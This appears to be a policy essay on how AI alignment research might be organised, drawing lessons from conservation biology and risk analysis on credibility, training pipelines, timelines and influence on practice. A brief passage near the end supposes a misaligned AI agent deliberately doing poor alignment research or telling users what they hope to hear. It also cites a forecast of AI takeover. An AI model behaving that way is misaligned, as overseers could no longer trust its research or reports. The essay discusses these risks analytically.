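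Gardner and Bullock (2021) argued in *In the Climate Emergency, Conservation Must Become Survival Ecology* that scientists should take part in non-violent civil disobedience, publicly and as scientists, because neither research nor advocacy had done much to slow the destruction of nature. They pointed out that the world spends about $24 billion a year on protected areas, roughly the size of the beard-grooming industry. They also argued that conservation scientists lose trust when they claim to be neutral, because the field obviously regards biological diversity as good.

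### Experiments on advocacy and trust

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. Some versions only described evidence or policy options, and others called for action. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that people trusted him less only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations.

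Dr Wilson lost no credibility when he recommended cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations, which is also a specific policy, so people may have reacted more to what he recommended than to his making a recommendation. One of the researchers wrote in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation, that conservatives trusted him less whether or not he advocated anything. Participants rated all his posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment didn't test openly partisan statements. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the results, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

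In a Dutch experiment, reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 people were given an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, an invented professor stuck to the facts. In the other, he told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found him slightly more credible when he gave advice, especially because he seemed to care more about society. His example may have helped as much as his advice, and few people feel strongly about garden tiles. Even so, people who were less worried about climate change tended to trust him less when he gave advice.

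Results vary more in experiments on protest. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read an article about a protest against offshore drilling. Depending on the version, an environmental scientist joined the protest, endorsed it or didn't appear. Trust in environmental scientists in general was about the same across versions, and the results were 38 times more likely if the scientist's role made no difference than if it did. For trust in the individual scientist, that ratio was less than two, which is very weak evidence. The scientist's involvement also didn't reduce support for drilling.

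*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted scientists less when they engaged in activism. In the first experiment, 491 Americans compared a scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist who had recently been arrested for blocking trains with one who only taught and did research. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

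| What people rated | Activist | Other scientist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (rallies) | 5.44 | 5.65 | 0.15 |
| Expertise (blocking trains) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Integrity (blocking trains) | 5.33 | 5.98 | 0.47 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (blocking trains) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |

The two teams made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues didn't describe a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, so they couldn't tell whether people would have trusted such a scientist more. Thürmer and colleagues did include a scientist who wasn't an activist, but each participant read about both scientists, one after the other, which makes the contrast sharper than it usually is in real life. The activist in their first experiment also said there was no strong divide between their research and activism, and that remark may have reduced trust more than the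 rallies did.

A third experiment suggests the remark could matter. Bienzeisler and Post, in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, compared two ways for a scientist to recommend a policy. One scientist claimed that science proved the policy right. The other kept scientific and political claims separate and admitted that one discipline can't answer the whole question. The second approach reduced the political divide in trust, mainly by raising trust among people whose politics the advice challenged most.

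*Preregistration*, the plan for a large American study of trust in climate scientists, cites less encouraging earlier work by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland. They found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change their behavior.

Advocacy may be riskier for an institution than for an individual. In 2020 *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, describes a later experiment in which news of the endorsement greatly reduced trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters. They also asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines and trusted scientists in general less. Biden's supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, if at all. Pielke has long quarreled with climate scientists over their politics, but others ran the experiment.

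These results fit the risk analysts' compromise fairly well. A researcher can usually recommend something without losing much credibility by making clear where the evidence ends and the recommendation begins. When a journal or society endorses a candidate, members who disagree lose credibility too. But nearly all this evidence is about the climate, which already divides Americans by party, and it measures what the public thinks of a stranger. An alignment researcher may need to convince an official or an engineer who can read the paper.

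### How alignment looks to outsiders

Alignment researchers have built much of their community outside universities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace this community to three ideas: AI safety itself, existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). They describe these ideas spreading through online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

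A community that gives career advice can easily end up with members who agree. Suppose 10% of computer science graduates think AI could cause a catastrophe, and a new field recruits only from that group. Everyone in the field will think the danger is real, although 90% of graduates don't. So an outsider can learn very little from agreement within the field. The same is true of agreement within an AI company if people who fear the technology don't apply for jobs there.

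Forecasts are more useful to an outsider because people can check some of them. If alignment researchers predict that models will start to recognise tests by a certain date, anyone can later see whether they were right. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, but a good record on smaller questions is some reason to take it seriously.

Critics have used Ahmed and colleagues' account to question the field's influence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* links the account to the belief that AI is inherently dangerous, however people use it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is more sympathetic, arguing that researchers who worry about extinction built their own intellectual world and left behind academia's problems, but perhaps also some of its strengths.

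One of those strengths is criticism from people who don't share the cause. Suppose a paper finds that models deceive their users less often than earlier studies suggested. Reviewers in a separate alignment discipline might worry, as Vellend's reviewer did, about how others would use the result, since companies could cite it to justify doing less testing. Reviewers who work for those companies might accept it too readily. The editor of a shared society's journal could more easily ask one reviewer from each side, and perhaps a statistician with no stake in the answer. Outsiders have more reason to believe a finding when a reviewer who wanted to reject it found no good reason to.

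Any journal could go further and accept papers before anyone knows the results. Dablander and colleagues published their experiment this way, as a registered report. Reviewers judge the question and the methods first, and the journal then agrees to publish whatever the researchers find if they follow the plan. Because this review happens before there are results, reviewers can't demand more evidence for an answer they dislike. The format suits an experiment on whether a training method reduces deception, but it suits exploratory work less well, because researchers can't plan for a behaviour they haven't discovered.

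### What a conference acceptance is worth now

People who want alignment to stay in machine learning often cite the credibility of mainstream peer review. But AI has made papers much easier to write, so readers may now learn less about an author from a paper's acceptance.

The change is clearest in theoretical computer science. Feige writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI tools increasingly produce work as good as papers at the major conferences, almost by themselves. The programme committee of STOC, one of those conferences, warns in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them.

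For 2027 the committee limited authors to five submissions each. The submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice the roughly 800 at earlier editions. If every paper needs three ten-hour reviews, the time needed for reviewing has grown from 24,000 hours to about 50,000.

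The video tests whether authors understand their own proofs, which reviewers used to take for granted. When writing a difficult proof took months, a correct proof was good evidence that its author understood it. A computer can now check many proofs, so readers may know that a theorem is true without knowing whether any of its authors can explain it. In alignment, somebody also has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions describe real AI systems. A proof that a model will behave safely has little value if it assumes that the model can't distinguish a test from ordinary use.

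Conferences have different rules on whether reviewers may use AI. STOC offered authors an automated review of their papers in 2026 and will let reviewers use AI in 2027. AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, forbids reviewers to write reviews with a language model or let one judge a paper for them, but authors may use AI if they disclose how. A hiring committee that sees both conferences on a CV would need to know these rules to understand what each acceptance means.

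ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, now allows an author at most 20 submissions, and only one if the author has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The limit on new authors could affect alignment more than most subjects. A psychologist or mathematician with thirty years of publications would count as new, while a student with one computer vision paper would not.

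AI may also make research easier to check. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check of its main claim, no doubt partly because repeating an experiment takes time and earns little credit. If researchers release their code and data, AI agents could repeat many of these experiments cheaply, and a journal could publish the result beside the paper. The agents would still repeat any mistake in the experiment's design, and they couldn't repeat a test of an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

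## Where researchers are trained, where they go, and how much time there is

An AI agent may soon be able to repeat most published alignment experiments, but someone still has to know which experiments are worth doing. People usually learn this over several years from a more experienced researcher. A separate discipline would have to arrange this training itself, while alignment researchers inside machine learning can use the field's existing doctoral programs. Members of a shared society would already have trained in another field.

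### A doctorate in risk analysis

Risk analysts spent much of their society's first twenty years arguing about how to train their successors. At the 1991 annual meeting, John Graham chaired a panel on whether universities should offer a doctorate in risk analysis. Tony Cox, a consultant from Denver, was in favour, and said the field already existed and had grown up largely outside universities. Lester Lave of Carnegie Mellon University disagreed. He thought universities awarded doctorates mainly to fill academic posts in the basic sciences. Other academics wanted students to be able to take a doctorate in risk analysis, but with a solid background in an established discipline. Deisler and Schwing report that Graham doubted universities were organised to support the mix of disciplines a risk department would need.

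Someone in the audience pointed out that people had once had the same argument about systems engineering, which everyone now accepted, and expected this one to fade in 10 or 20 years. But in 2017, 26 years later, Aven acknowledged that risk analysis was still not broadly accepted as a science.

In the meantime, students at university risk centres researched risk as part of a degree in their main subject. The oil company Chevron offered a two-year fellowship in risk analysis to people with a doctorate in science, mathematics or engineering. It worked much like today's alignment fellowships, which also retrain people from other fields.

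In 1998 the society tried to get the government to pay for university centres. Its president, Yacov Haimes, sent a proposal to the White House, every Cabinet member, Congressional leaders and the main agencies that used risk analysis. By the autumn he had sent over 200 letters and received about two dozen favourable replies, but nobody committed any money. The society's education committee settled for a newsletter column that told students where they could find courses. By 2000 the society had more than 2,200 members, yet its incoming president complained that outsiders didn't recognise the field as a discipline.

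A mass mailing is a weak test of demand, and many of these agencies were already hiring risk analysts. But each agency needed only a few, and could hire them from engineering or toxicology departments at no extra cost. Alignment may have the same problem. A developer or government institute has little reason to pay for a new department if it can hire a good machine learning graduate and train them in a few months.

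Conservation biologists had their own degree programs much sooner, within a few years of founding their society. Their graduates didn't necessarily have an advantage in the job market, because the agencies and advocacy groups that did much of the practical work could also hire ecologists or foresters. The existence of a degree shows that universities could attract students, but it is much weaker evidence that employers preferred its graduates.

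### An engineer's view of the society

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's career is an example of how a university can train risk analysts without a department of risk analysis. She wrote her Stanford doctorate on earthquake risk, taught in MIT's civil engineering department and then returned to Stanford to teach industrial engineering. In a 2015 interview, ETHW's *Oral-History:Elisabeth Paté-Cornell*, she said she had five doctoral students and had just admitted a sixth. They worked on problems as different as satellite design and counterterrorism, but all in an engineering department.

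Paté-Cornell joined the Society for Risk Analysis soon after it began because she hoped to learn from other kinds of analysts. She told Deisler and Schwing that the social scientists were often negative about engineers' methods, sometimes for what she considered political reasons, but that they made engineers look at their own work more critically. But many engineers lost interest and stopped coming to the annual meeting. When she organised the meeting as president-elect, she tried to attract engineering papers again and only partly succeeded. She thought that members in general didn't seem to value engineering risk analysis much, and that a specialist conference on safety assessment was becoming a better place to present it.

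John Garrick, an earlier president, had proposed separate divisions in 1990 to win the engineers back. Some members thought "divisions" was the wrong word for a society meant to bring people together, so the society set up "specialty groups" instead. By 1996, its advisory board was complaining that the groups and local chapters were often divisive and had brought in fewer members than hoped. Seven of the nine groups still existed in 2000. In 2015, Paté-Cornell said the balance between engineers and social scientists was still a challenge.

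These engineers' training probably made it easier for them to leave. An engineering professor whose students, promotions and prizes all come from engineering loses little by skipping a risk conference. Paté-Cornell said that her election to the National Academy of Engineering had really affected her career. Members could leave a shared alignment society just as easily unless it helped them train students or find jobs.

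### From a short course to a first job

Newcomers to alignment usually start with a short course and then apply for a fellowship, where they spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists dozens of programmes for newcomers, most of which say applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning.

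| Programme | Format | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks in London | Training in machine learning engineering, with travel, meals and accommodation paid |
| SPAR | Three months, part-time and online | A mentor and a place on a small research team |
| Pivotal | Nine weeks, full-time in London | £6,000–8,000, plus at least £2,500 for computing |
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time in Berkeley or London | $15,000, plus $24,000 for computing |

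AI Safety Camp runs part-time online projects. MATS offers its fellows extensions of 6 to 12 months, and according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to 6 months.

Larkin quotes estimates that the selective full-time training programmes accept roughly 3–10% of applicants and the part-time ones closer to 20%. Anthropic's fellowship received over 2,000 applications and accepted about 1.6%, or a little over 30 people. MATS received 2,368 applications for summer 2026 and accepted about 5%, or nearly 120 people.

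Even if a programme doesn't require publications, applicants without them may not get in. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes applying with a first-author conference paper and a summer internship spent testing AI systems for weaknesses. People without such a record compete with applicants like this. Applying also takes time. If each applicant spent 20 hours on an application and one in 20 got in, applicants would together spend 400 hours for each place. That is ten working weeks, not much less than the 12 weeks of a MATS fellowship. Someone who applies to several programmes, as yeedrag did, may spend much longer than 20 hours.

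*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes alignment as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. MATS has 20 applicants for every place, so it clearly isn't short of people who want to help. Willing mentors weren't scarce either for its winter programme in early 2025, when 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows and MATS accepted about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. The shortage may be of experienced researchers, or of money and staff to run a bigger programme. A university degree would help with experience, but only after several years.

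### What fellows work on and what becomes of them

Mentors and programme staff decide what most newcomers learn. In December 2026, Garg collected the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each project by theme for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg, who had been applying for such positions mostly without success, treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next group of researchers should know.

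Looking at the projects training programmes offer is a sensible way to see where a field without degrees is heading, though the programmes differ a lot in size. SPAR offered over 130 projects in spring 2026, so a simple count would mostly reflect part-time work. Programme staff can also change research priorities quite quickly. For winter 2025, MATS cut the share of interpretability projects and added more on testing and supervising models. A university department would have needed to hire new lecturers to make the same change, and its existing lecturers would still have had permanent jobs.

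*Where do AI safety fellows go* follows 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The author calls this preliminary, because AI tools extracted some of the data and judging who worked in AI safety was subjective. The sample also covers only a third to a half of all alumni. One reader noticed that MATS claimed 446 alumni, while the author had found 218. People who leave the field are probably less likely to mention the fellowship on their profile, and if only half of the missing alumni stayed, the overall share still in AI safety would be about 60–65%.

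In the same data, newcomers seem less likely to move from one programme to the next than the table above might imply. Only 12.4% of the alumni had done another fellowship first, and 11.1% did one afterwards. Some may have left a less prestigious programme off their profile, but most of these fellowships seem to recruit people directly from other fields, as supporters of a shared society would want.

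Staying in the field is also different from having a job in it. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports what people were doing by December 2024, within five months of finishing a MATS extension.

| What they were doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% |
| A doctorate | 22% |
| No job yet | 17% |
| Working at a technical safety organisation | 6% |
| Building up skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% |

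Of the 36 people in this group, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6%, about two people, were at a technical safety organisation. They had all done well enough to win an extension, and three-quarters had published something. An independent researcher depends on the next grant, and may find it hard to get a mortgage and even harder to train a student. The UK AI Security Institute and other employers have grown since 2024, so fellows who finish now may have better job prospects.

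Some fellows do very well. Joseph Bloom, who has a degree in computational biology and statistics, was a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to his profile on the MATS site, and has mentored at another fellowship, LASR Labs. Marius Hobbhahn, another former fellow, says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. These testimonials come from MATS's own advertising, and both men might have succeeded anyway. Nobody has yet measured what share of fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship.

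*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* objects that nearly all these programmes train researchers, although many people in the field agree that research isn't its most neglected career. The field also needs people to run institutes, manage grants and explain results to officials. A separate discipline might make this worse, because academics usually reward research above everything else. Risk analysts had noticed a similar gap, and the plan behind their 1998 letters asked for only a few doctorates and also proposed short courses for mid-career professionals.

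### Why developers attract people

Trained researchers can usually earn more and run larger experiments at an AI developer than anywhere else. Nonprofits have started to compete on pay. Larkin lists a MATS residency of 6 to 24 months that pays up to 30 people $155,000–285,000 a year each. But developers can also offer shares that may become worth far more than the salary.

Computing power is harder to match. At $10 per million tokens, the $24,000 a MATS fellow gets would pay for 2,400 trials of a task that uses a million tokens. If the model passed every trial, the fellow could be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 800 attempts. A researcher who wants to rule out much rarer failures needs far more money or an employer that owns the computers.

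Many people see this as a drain. Donors pay to train researchers, developers hire the best of them, and universities and nonprofits lose people who could have taught students and criticised those developers freely. A professor who leaves for a company might otherwise have trained ten doctoral students over the rest of a career, so a single departure can leave the field with many fewer researchers.

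Others see it as influence, because someone has to do alignment work where companies train the models. The benefit depends largely on whom the company would have hired instead. If a fellow takes a job that an equally careful person would otherwise have had, the company is no safer and the nonprofit has one fewer researcher. If the company would have hired someone with no interest in alignment, or had no alignment post at all, the move could help a lot. The benefit also depends on whether the person still works on alignment two years later, since a skilled engineer on a safety team can easily move to a product team.

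The available figures don't show whether alignment research suffers when researchers go to AI developers. Most of the fellowship alumni who stayed in the field worked at nonprofits, but a nonprofit may be losing its two best people to developers while the totals hardly change. Fellowships could help by reporting what their alumni at developers work on and whether they can publish it.

The training route makes it easier for researchers to join a developer. Larkin notes that MATS fellows work with mentors from major AI companies and often go on to jobs there. This also gives machine learning a lot of influence over a community that sometimes thinks of itself as separate.

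### Three years or fourteen

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Later that month the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). These are forecasts of different events, but either event would largely end the value of training human alignment researchers, because it would be too late after a takeover and machines could do the job after full automation.

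Both older fields needed more than three years. Conservation biologists took 15 years to get from their first international conference to their first textbooks. Risk analysts started faster, with a journal about 18 months after their first planning meeting, but still had no agreed degree twenty years later. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in alignment in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. The two-year master's planned at the University of Florida would not produce its first graduates until 2029, even if it could open in autumn 2027.

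A simple model shows how much the forecasts matter. Suppose a short programme produces one unit of useful research each year, starting in the first year. A degree costs the same and produces three units a year, because its graduates know more, but only from the sixth year. Let *h* be the chance each year that time runs out. The chance that there is still time at the end of year *k* is (1 − *h*)^*k*. Adding up the years gives these expected totals:

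Short programme: (1 − *h*)/*h*

Degree: 3(1 − *h*)⁶/*h*

The degree is better when 3(1 − *h*)⁵ is greater than 1, which means *h* must be below about 20% a year.

| Forecast | *h* | Short programme | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that time runs out by 2040 | 4.8% | 20 | 46 |
| Even chance within three years | 20.6% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 70% chance within three years | 33.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

With Erdil's median, the degree is clearly the better choice. It would still be better if its graduates were only 1.5 times as productive, since the limit on *h* would then be about 8%. Christiano didn't give a number in that remark, but if "high" means an even chance, the two options are almost equal. Giving up on the degree altogether therefore makes sense only for people who are very pessimistic about the next three years or doubtful about the benefits of a degree.

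The model leaves out some important factors, including the timing of research and the scarcity of teachers. Research done shortly before a dangerous system appears may be more useful than the same research done ten years earlier, because it can use AI models that resemble the dangerous one. A professor who spends 2027 designing a syllabus can't spend it testing models, and if Christiano is right, that might be one of the last years in which such work matters.

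Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Someone who accepts his forecasts should start a degree but still want a good part of the field to be ready for the next two years.

The choice is easier for a journal than for a department. The Alignment Journal is already inviting papers, so it could improve the evidence available in 2027 and 2028. It could also be useful for a short time and then close, which a department can't do because it has to commit to its staff and students for several years.

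If time is short, the best source of new researchers is people who already have most of the skills they need. A safety engineer, unlike a first-year student, can learn enough about language models in a few months to criticise a developer's safety case. Larkin lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. A shared society could recruit such people without asking them to change profession, which gives it an advantage over a separate discipline if time is short. If there is more time, the better arrangement is whichever can train students well. By 2040 there would be time for almost three successive cohorts to complete five-year doctorates.

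Always choosing the fast option is risky. In 2016, when Amodei and his colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, someone could have dismissed a ten-year plan for an alignment degree as too slow, but a plan started then would have been finished by now.

### When AI does the research

These calculations assume that people will keep doing most of the research, which may not be true for long. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

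Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it could get the same result with about 43% of the computing power. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model that month would have been about a quarter as efficient as those attempts.

Supporters of fellowships and degrees often say these programs teach research taste, the ability to tell a promising experiment from a waste of time. Models now seem to have a good deal of it, at least where an experiment's outcome can be scored. Many alignment questions can be scored, such as which of two training methods makes a model less likely to cheat, but researchers don't agree on what success would look like for others. Results on eight problems in general AI research don't show how well a model would choose among questions of this second kind.

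If AI systems could do research cheaply, computing power would limit alignment research more than staff would. Suppose an institute has $1 million, and each project costs $20,000 in staff time and $20,000 in computing. It can do 25 projects. If AI reduces the staff cost to $2,000, it can do 45, and computing takes up about nine-tenths of the budget. Hiring more fellows would then help much less than buying more computing power. Choosing experiments more efficiently would let the institute do more with its budget, but AI companies have the same models and far more computers. Unless somebody pays for computing power outside these companies, more alignment research will probably happen inside them, whatever institutions the field sets up.

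People would also have to decide whether to believe the results. A misaligned AI agent might do poor alignment research on purpose, or report what its users hope to hear. If it writes 100 papers a week, even an excellent reviewer can read only a few closely. The reviewer can get help from another model, but the two models may share blind spots.

Most people learn to spot bad experiments by running some. If AI agents do all the routine work, newcomers will lose much of that practice just when the field needs them to judge experiments. Fellowships could give fellows AI-written papers with planted mistakes and measure how many they find. The same test would show whether doctoral students in alignment find more mistakes than machine learning graduates with three months of training.

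## Whether the research changes how systems are built

A researcher who can spot every flawed experiment may still never affect how anyone builds an AI system. Conservation biologists and risk analysts worried about the same thing, because they hoped to improve decisions that foresters, factory owners and officials made. Both fields have since collected some evidence on how often those people listened.

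### Journals and recovery plans

After the US government lists a species as threatened or endangered, it prepares a recovery plan with goals for the species and tasks for reaching them. Stinchcombe, Moyle and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of the Academic Conservation Biology Literature on Endangered Species Recovery*, tested whether ideas from academic journals got into these plans. They used a database that the Society for Conservation Biology had helped build, with 136 approved plans covering 181 species. They counted each plan once, since the people who wrote a plan for several species probably made similar choices for all of them.

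The team chose four topics that academics had written a lot about:

- population viability analysis, which estimates how likely a population is to survive for a given time
- conservation genetics
- metapopulations, which are separate populations linked by animals or seeds that move between them
- corridors, which are strips of habitat that connect larger areas

For each topic, they searched an index of biology papers from 1980 to 1998 and found the year by which half the papers had appeared, which was 1996 for metapopulations and 1995 for the others. They then asked seven yes-or-no questions about each plan, such as whether it assigned anyone to collect data on the topic and whether that task had high priority. If journals influenced the plans, a larger share of the later plans should get a "yes". The 1995 cut-off left 100 earlier plans and 36 later ones.

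| What the plan did | Earlier plans | Later plans | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave viability information or called for it | 22% | 42% | Yes |
| Assigned tasks to collect viability information | 26% | 46% | Yes |
| Intended to use monitoring data in predictive models | 17% | 47% | Yes |
| Gave genetic information or called for it | 58.6% | 69.4% | No |
| Assigned tasks to collect genetic information | 54.1% | 73.5% | Yes |
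| Assigned genetic monitoring | 15.3% | 41.7% | Yes |
| Assigned monitoring of metapopulations | 79% | 95% | Marginal (p = 0.06) |
| Used the number or trend of subpopulations to judge recovery | 40% | 68% | Yes |

Corridors came up so rarely that the team split those plans at 1991, the median year of approval, and found no change. Across all four topics, 7 of the 20 tests were significant, whereas chance alone would usually produce about one.

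The plans clearly changed, but journals may not have been the reason. Genetic testing was also becoming easier, which could have encouraged academics and officials at the same time. Or officials may have been writing more thorough plans in general. Mentions of corridors are a partial check on this explanation, because more thorough plans should have included them more often too. But corridors are expensive and politically difficult, and academics disagreed about whether they worked.

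Officials were also more willing to add a task than to give it high priority. The share of plans that gave high priority to collecting data rose clearly for metapopulations, but not for viability, and the evidence of a rise for genetics was only marginal. A plan can't give everything high priority, and Stinchcombe and colleagues thought academics had offered little help in choosing between tasks. A manager with money for one study needed to know whether to measure genes or count animals, but most papers argued for the importance of a single topic.

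Academics wrote only 5% of the plans and sat on the recovery team for 34%, and neither figure rose over time. So their ideas could spread without much direct involvement from them, perhaps through government biologists who had read the journals or studied the subject at university. But the study didn't check whether anyone carried out the tasks in the plans.

### Research that nobody planned to use

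Later evidence on whether research led to action was worse. Many conservation biologists publish assessments of which areas most need protection. In *Knowing but not doing* (2008), Knight and colleagues reviewed these assessments and surveyed the people who wrote them. Two-thirds of the assessments led to no conservation action, mainly because most of the researchers had never planned for any.

That result is awkward for a crisis discipline. More than twenty years after Soulé's paper, conservation biologists had their own journals and degrees, but many still wrote studies that produced a map and led to no action. Knight and colleagues wanted researchers to get their questions from practitioners, and universities to reward staff for putting results into practice. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts, and people seldom understate their influence, so the true share of studies that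 led to no action may have been higher. But some of the papers may have been meant only to improve a method.

According to Fazey, conservation practitioners rarely applied primary studies and relied heavily on experience. From about 2001, supporters of evidence-based conservation tried to fix this with systematic reviews like those in medicine. Each review would summarize all the studies of an action, such as putting up nest boxes, for busy managers. Fazey supported such summaries but thought managers should combine them with their own experience.

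Summaries remove only one obstacle. In a survey by Sabo (2024), practitioners said they lacked the time, money and staff to use new tools and techniques, and they often heard about them by word of mouth. *Conservation, mismatch and the research–implementation gap* reports from a workshop that researchers and practitioners also differed in priorities and timing. An engineer with three weeks to prepare a model for release has much the same problem, and few of the safety papers at machine learning conferences would show that engineer which checks to run first.

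### A court case that made risk analysts necessary

Courts and agencies began to require the work of risk analysts, an advantage that most conservation biologists lacked. The most important case was about benzene, an ingredient of petrol and a raw material for plastics and detergents. By the mid-1970s researchers had good evidence that high exposure caused leukaemia, but little evidence about the effects of lower exposure.

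The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, generally presumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. Its policy was to set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million and that 35,000 workers would be exposed to less benzene. Part of the oil-refining industry would pay $82,000 for each worker protected.

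The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Stevens (1980) wrote the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. He held that before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that workers more likely than not faced a "significant" risk under the old one. OSHA had tried to make industry prove that benzene was safe, and Stevens held that Congress had not given it that power.

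Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't "significant", but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at current exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the one-in-a-thousand risk. OSHA rejected the estimate but offered none of its own.

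After this decision, an agency that wanted to regulate had good reason to employ people who could produce such numbers. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* credits the decision with giving risk assessment "a major push" inside agencies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) called it a landmark victory for supporters of quantitative risk assessment and noted that OSHA had fervently resisted the requirement.

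The practice began before the court's decision, however. The EPA finished its first risk assessment, on vinyl chloride, in December 1975 and published interim cancer guidelines the following year. In 1980 it applied its methods to a large number of carcinogens in water. It adopted the Red Book's principles after 1983 and issued a series of guidelines from 1986, first on cancer and other threats to health and later on harm to plants and animals.

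These guidelines also affected research, because scientists who disliked one of the EPA's default assumptions had a reason to collect evidence that might replace it. Deisler and Schwing describe this as a challenge that many scientists accepted. Alignment researchers might respond in the same way if a regulator wrote down what it would assume about an untested model.

Even so, risk analysts had less influence over an agency's priorities than over how it justified a particular rule. In 1987 EPA staff ranked 31 environmental problems by risk and found that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to their own estimates. More than two dozen states, cities, regions and tribes later tried similar rankings, but enthusiasm faded because the projects took so much time and expert effort.

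### Did the numbers slow regulation down?

OSHA had done the analysis by 1987, when it restored the limit of 1 part per million, nine years after its first attempt. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The campaign to weaken worker protections*, OSHA estimated that 95 of every 1,000 people who spent their working lives at the old limit would probably get leukaemia. That is far above Stevens's one in a thousand. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the industry witness's figure, because most workers breathed much less benzene than the old limit allowed.

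*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, by researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. But about 370 of the nearly 10,000 workers concerned were exposed to more than 10 parts per million, which was over even the old limit. The court's decision doesn't explain those exposures, and better enforcement might have prevented some of them.

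In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), the law professor Howard Latin argued that the problem extended well beyond benzene. He wrote that regulators, unlike scientists, can't simply wait for more evidence, because waiting is in effect a decision to let the exposure continue. Demanding "good science" therefore helps whoever benefits from the current rules. It also gives opponents more to dispute, since estimates of the danger from the sweetener saccharin differed by a factor of more than a million. Latin wanted agencies to choose openly among such estimates on grounds of policy as well as science.

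The National Academies found in 2009 that many EPA risk assessments were taking 10 to 20 years. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed this on extra procedures, changing priorities and the strict standard that courts applied.

Stevens had anticipated part of this criticism, writing that his test was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability or wait for workers to die, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. A second reply is that politicians were also to blame. A statement published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats agreed that the legal obstacles should be reduced, but said they didn't fully explain why OSHA had almost stopped issuing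 standards. The Labor Department first had to decide to act on a hazard, and the White House budget office had to approve the proposal.

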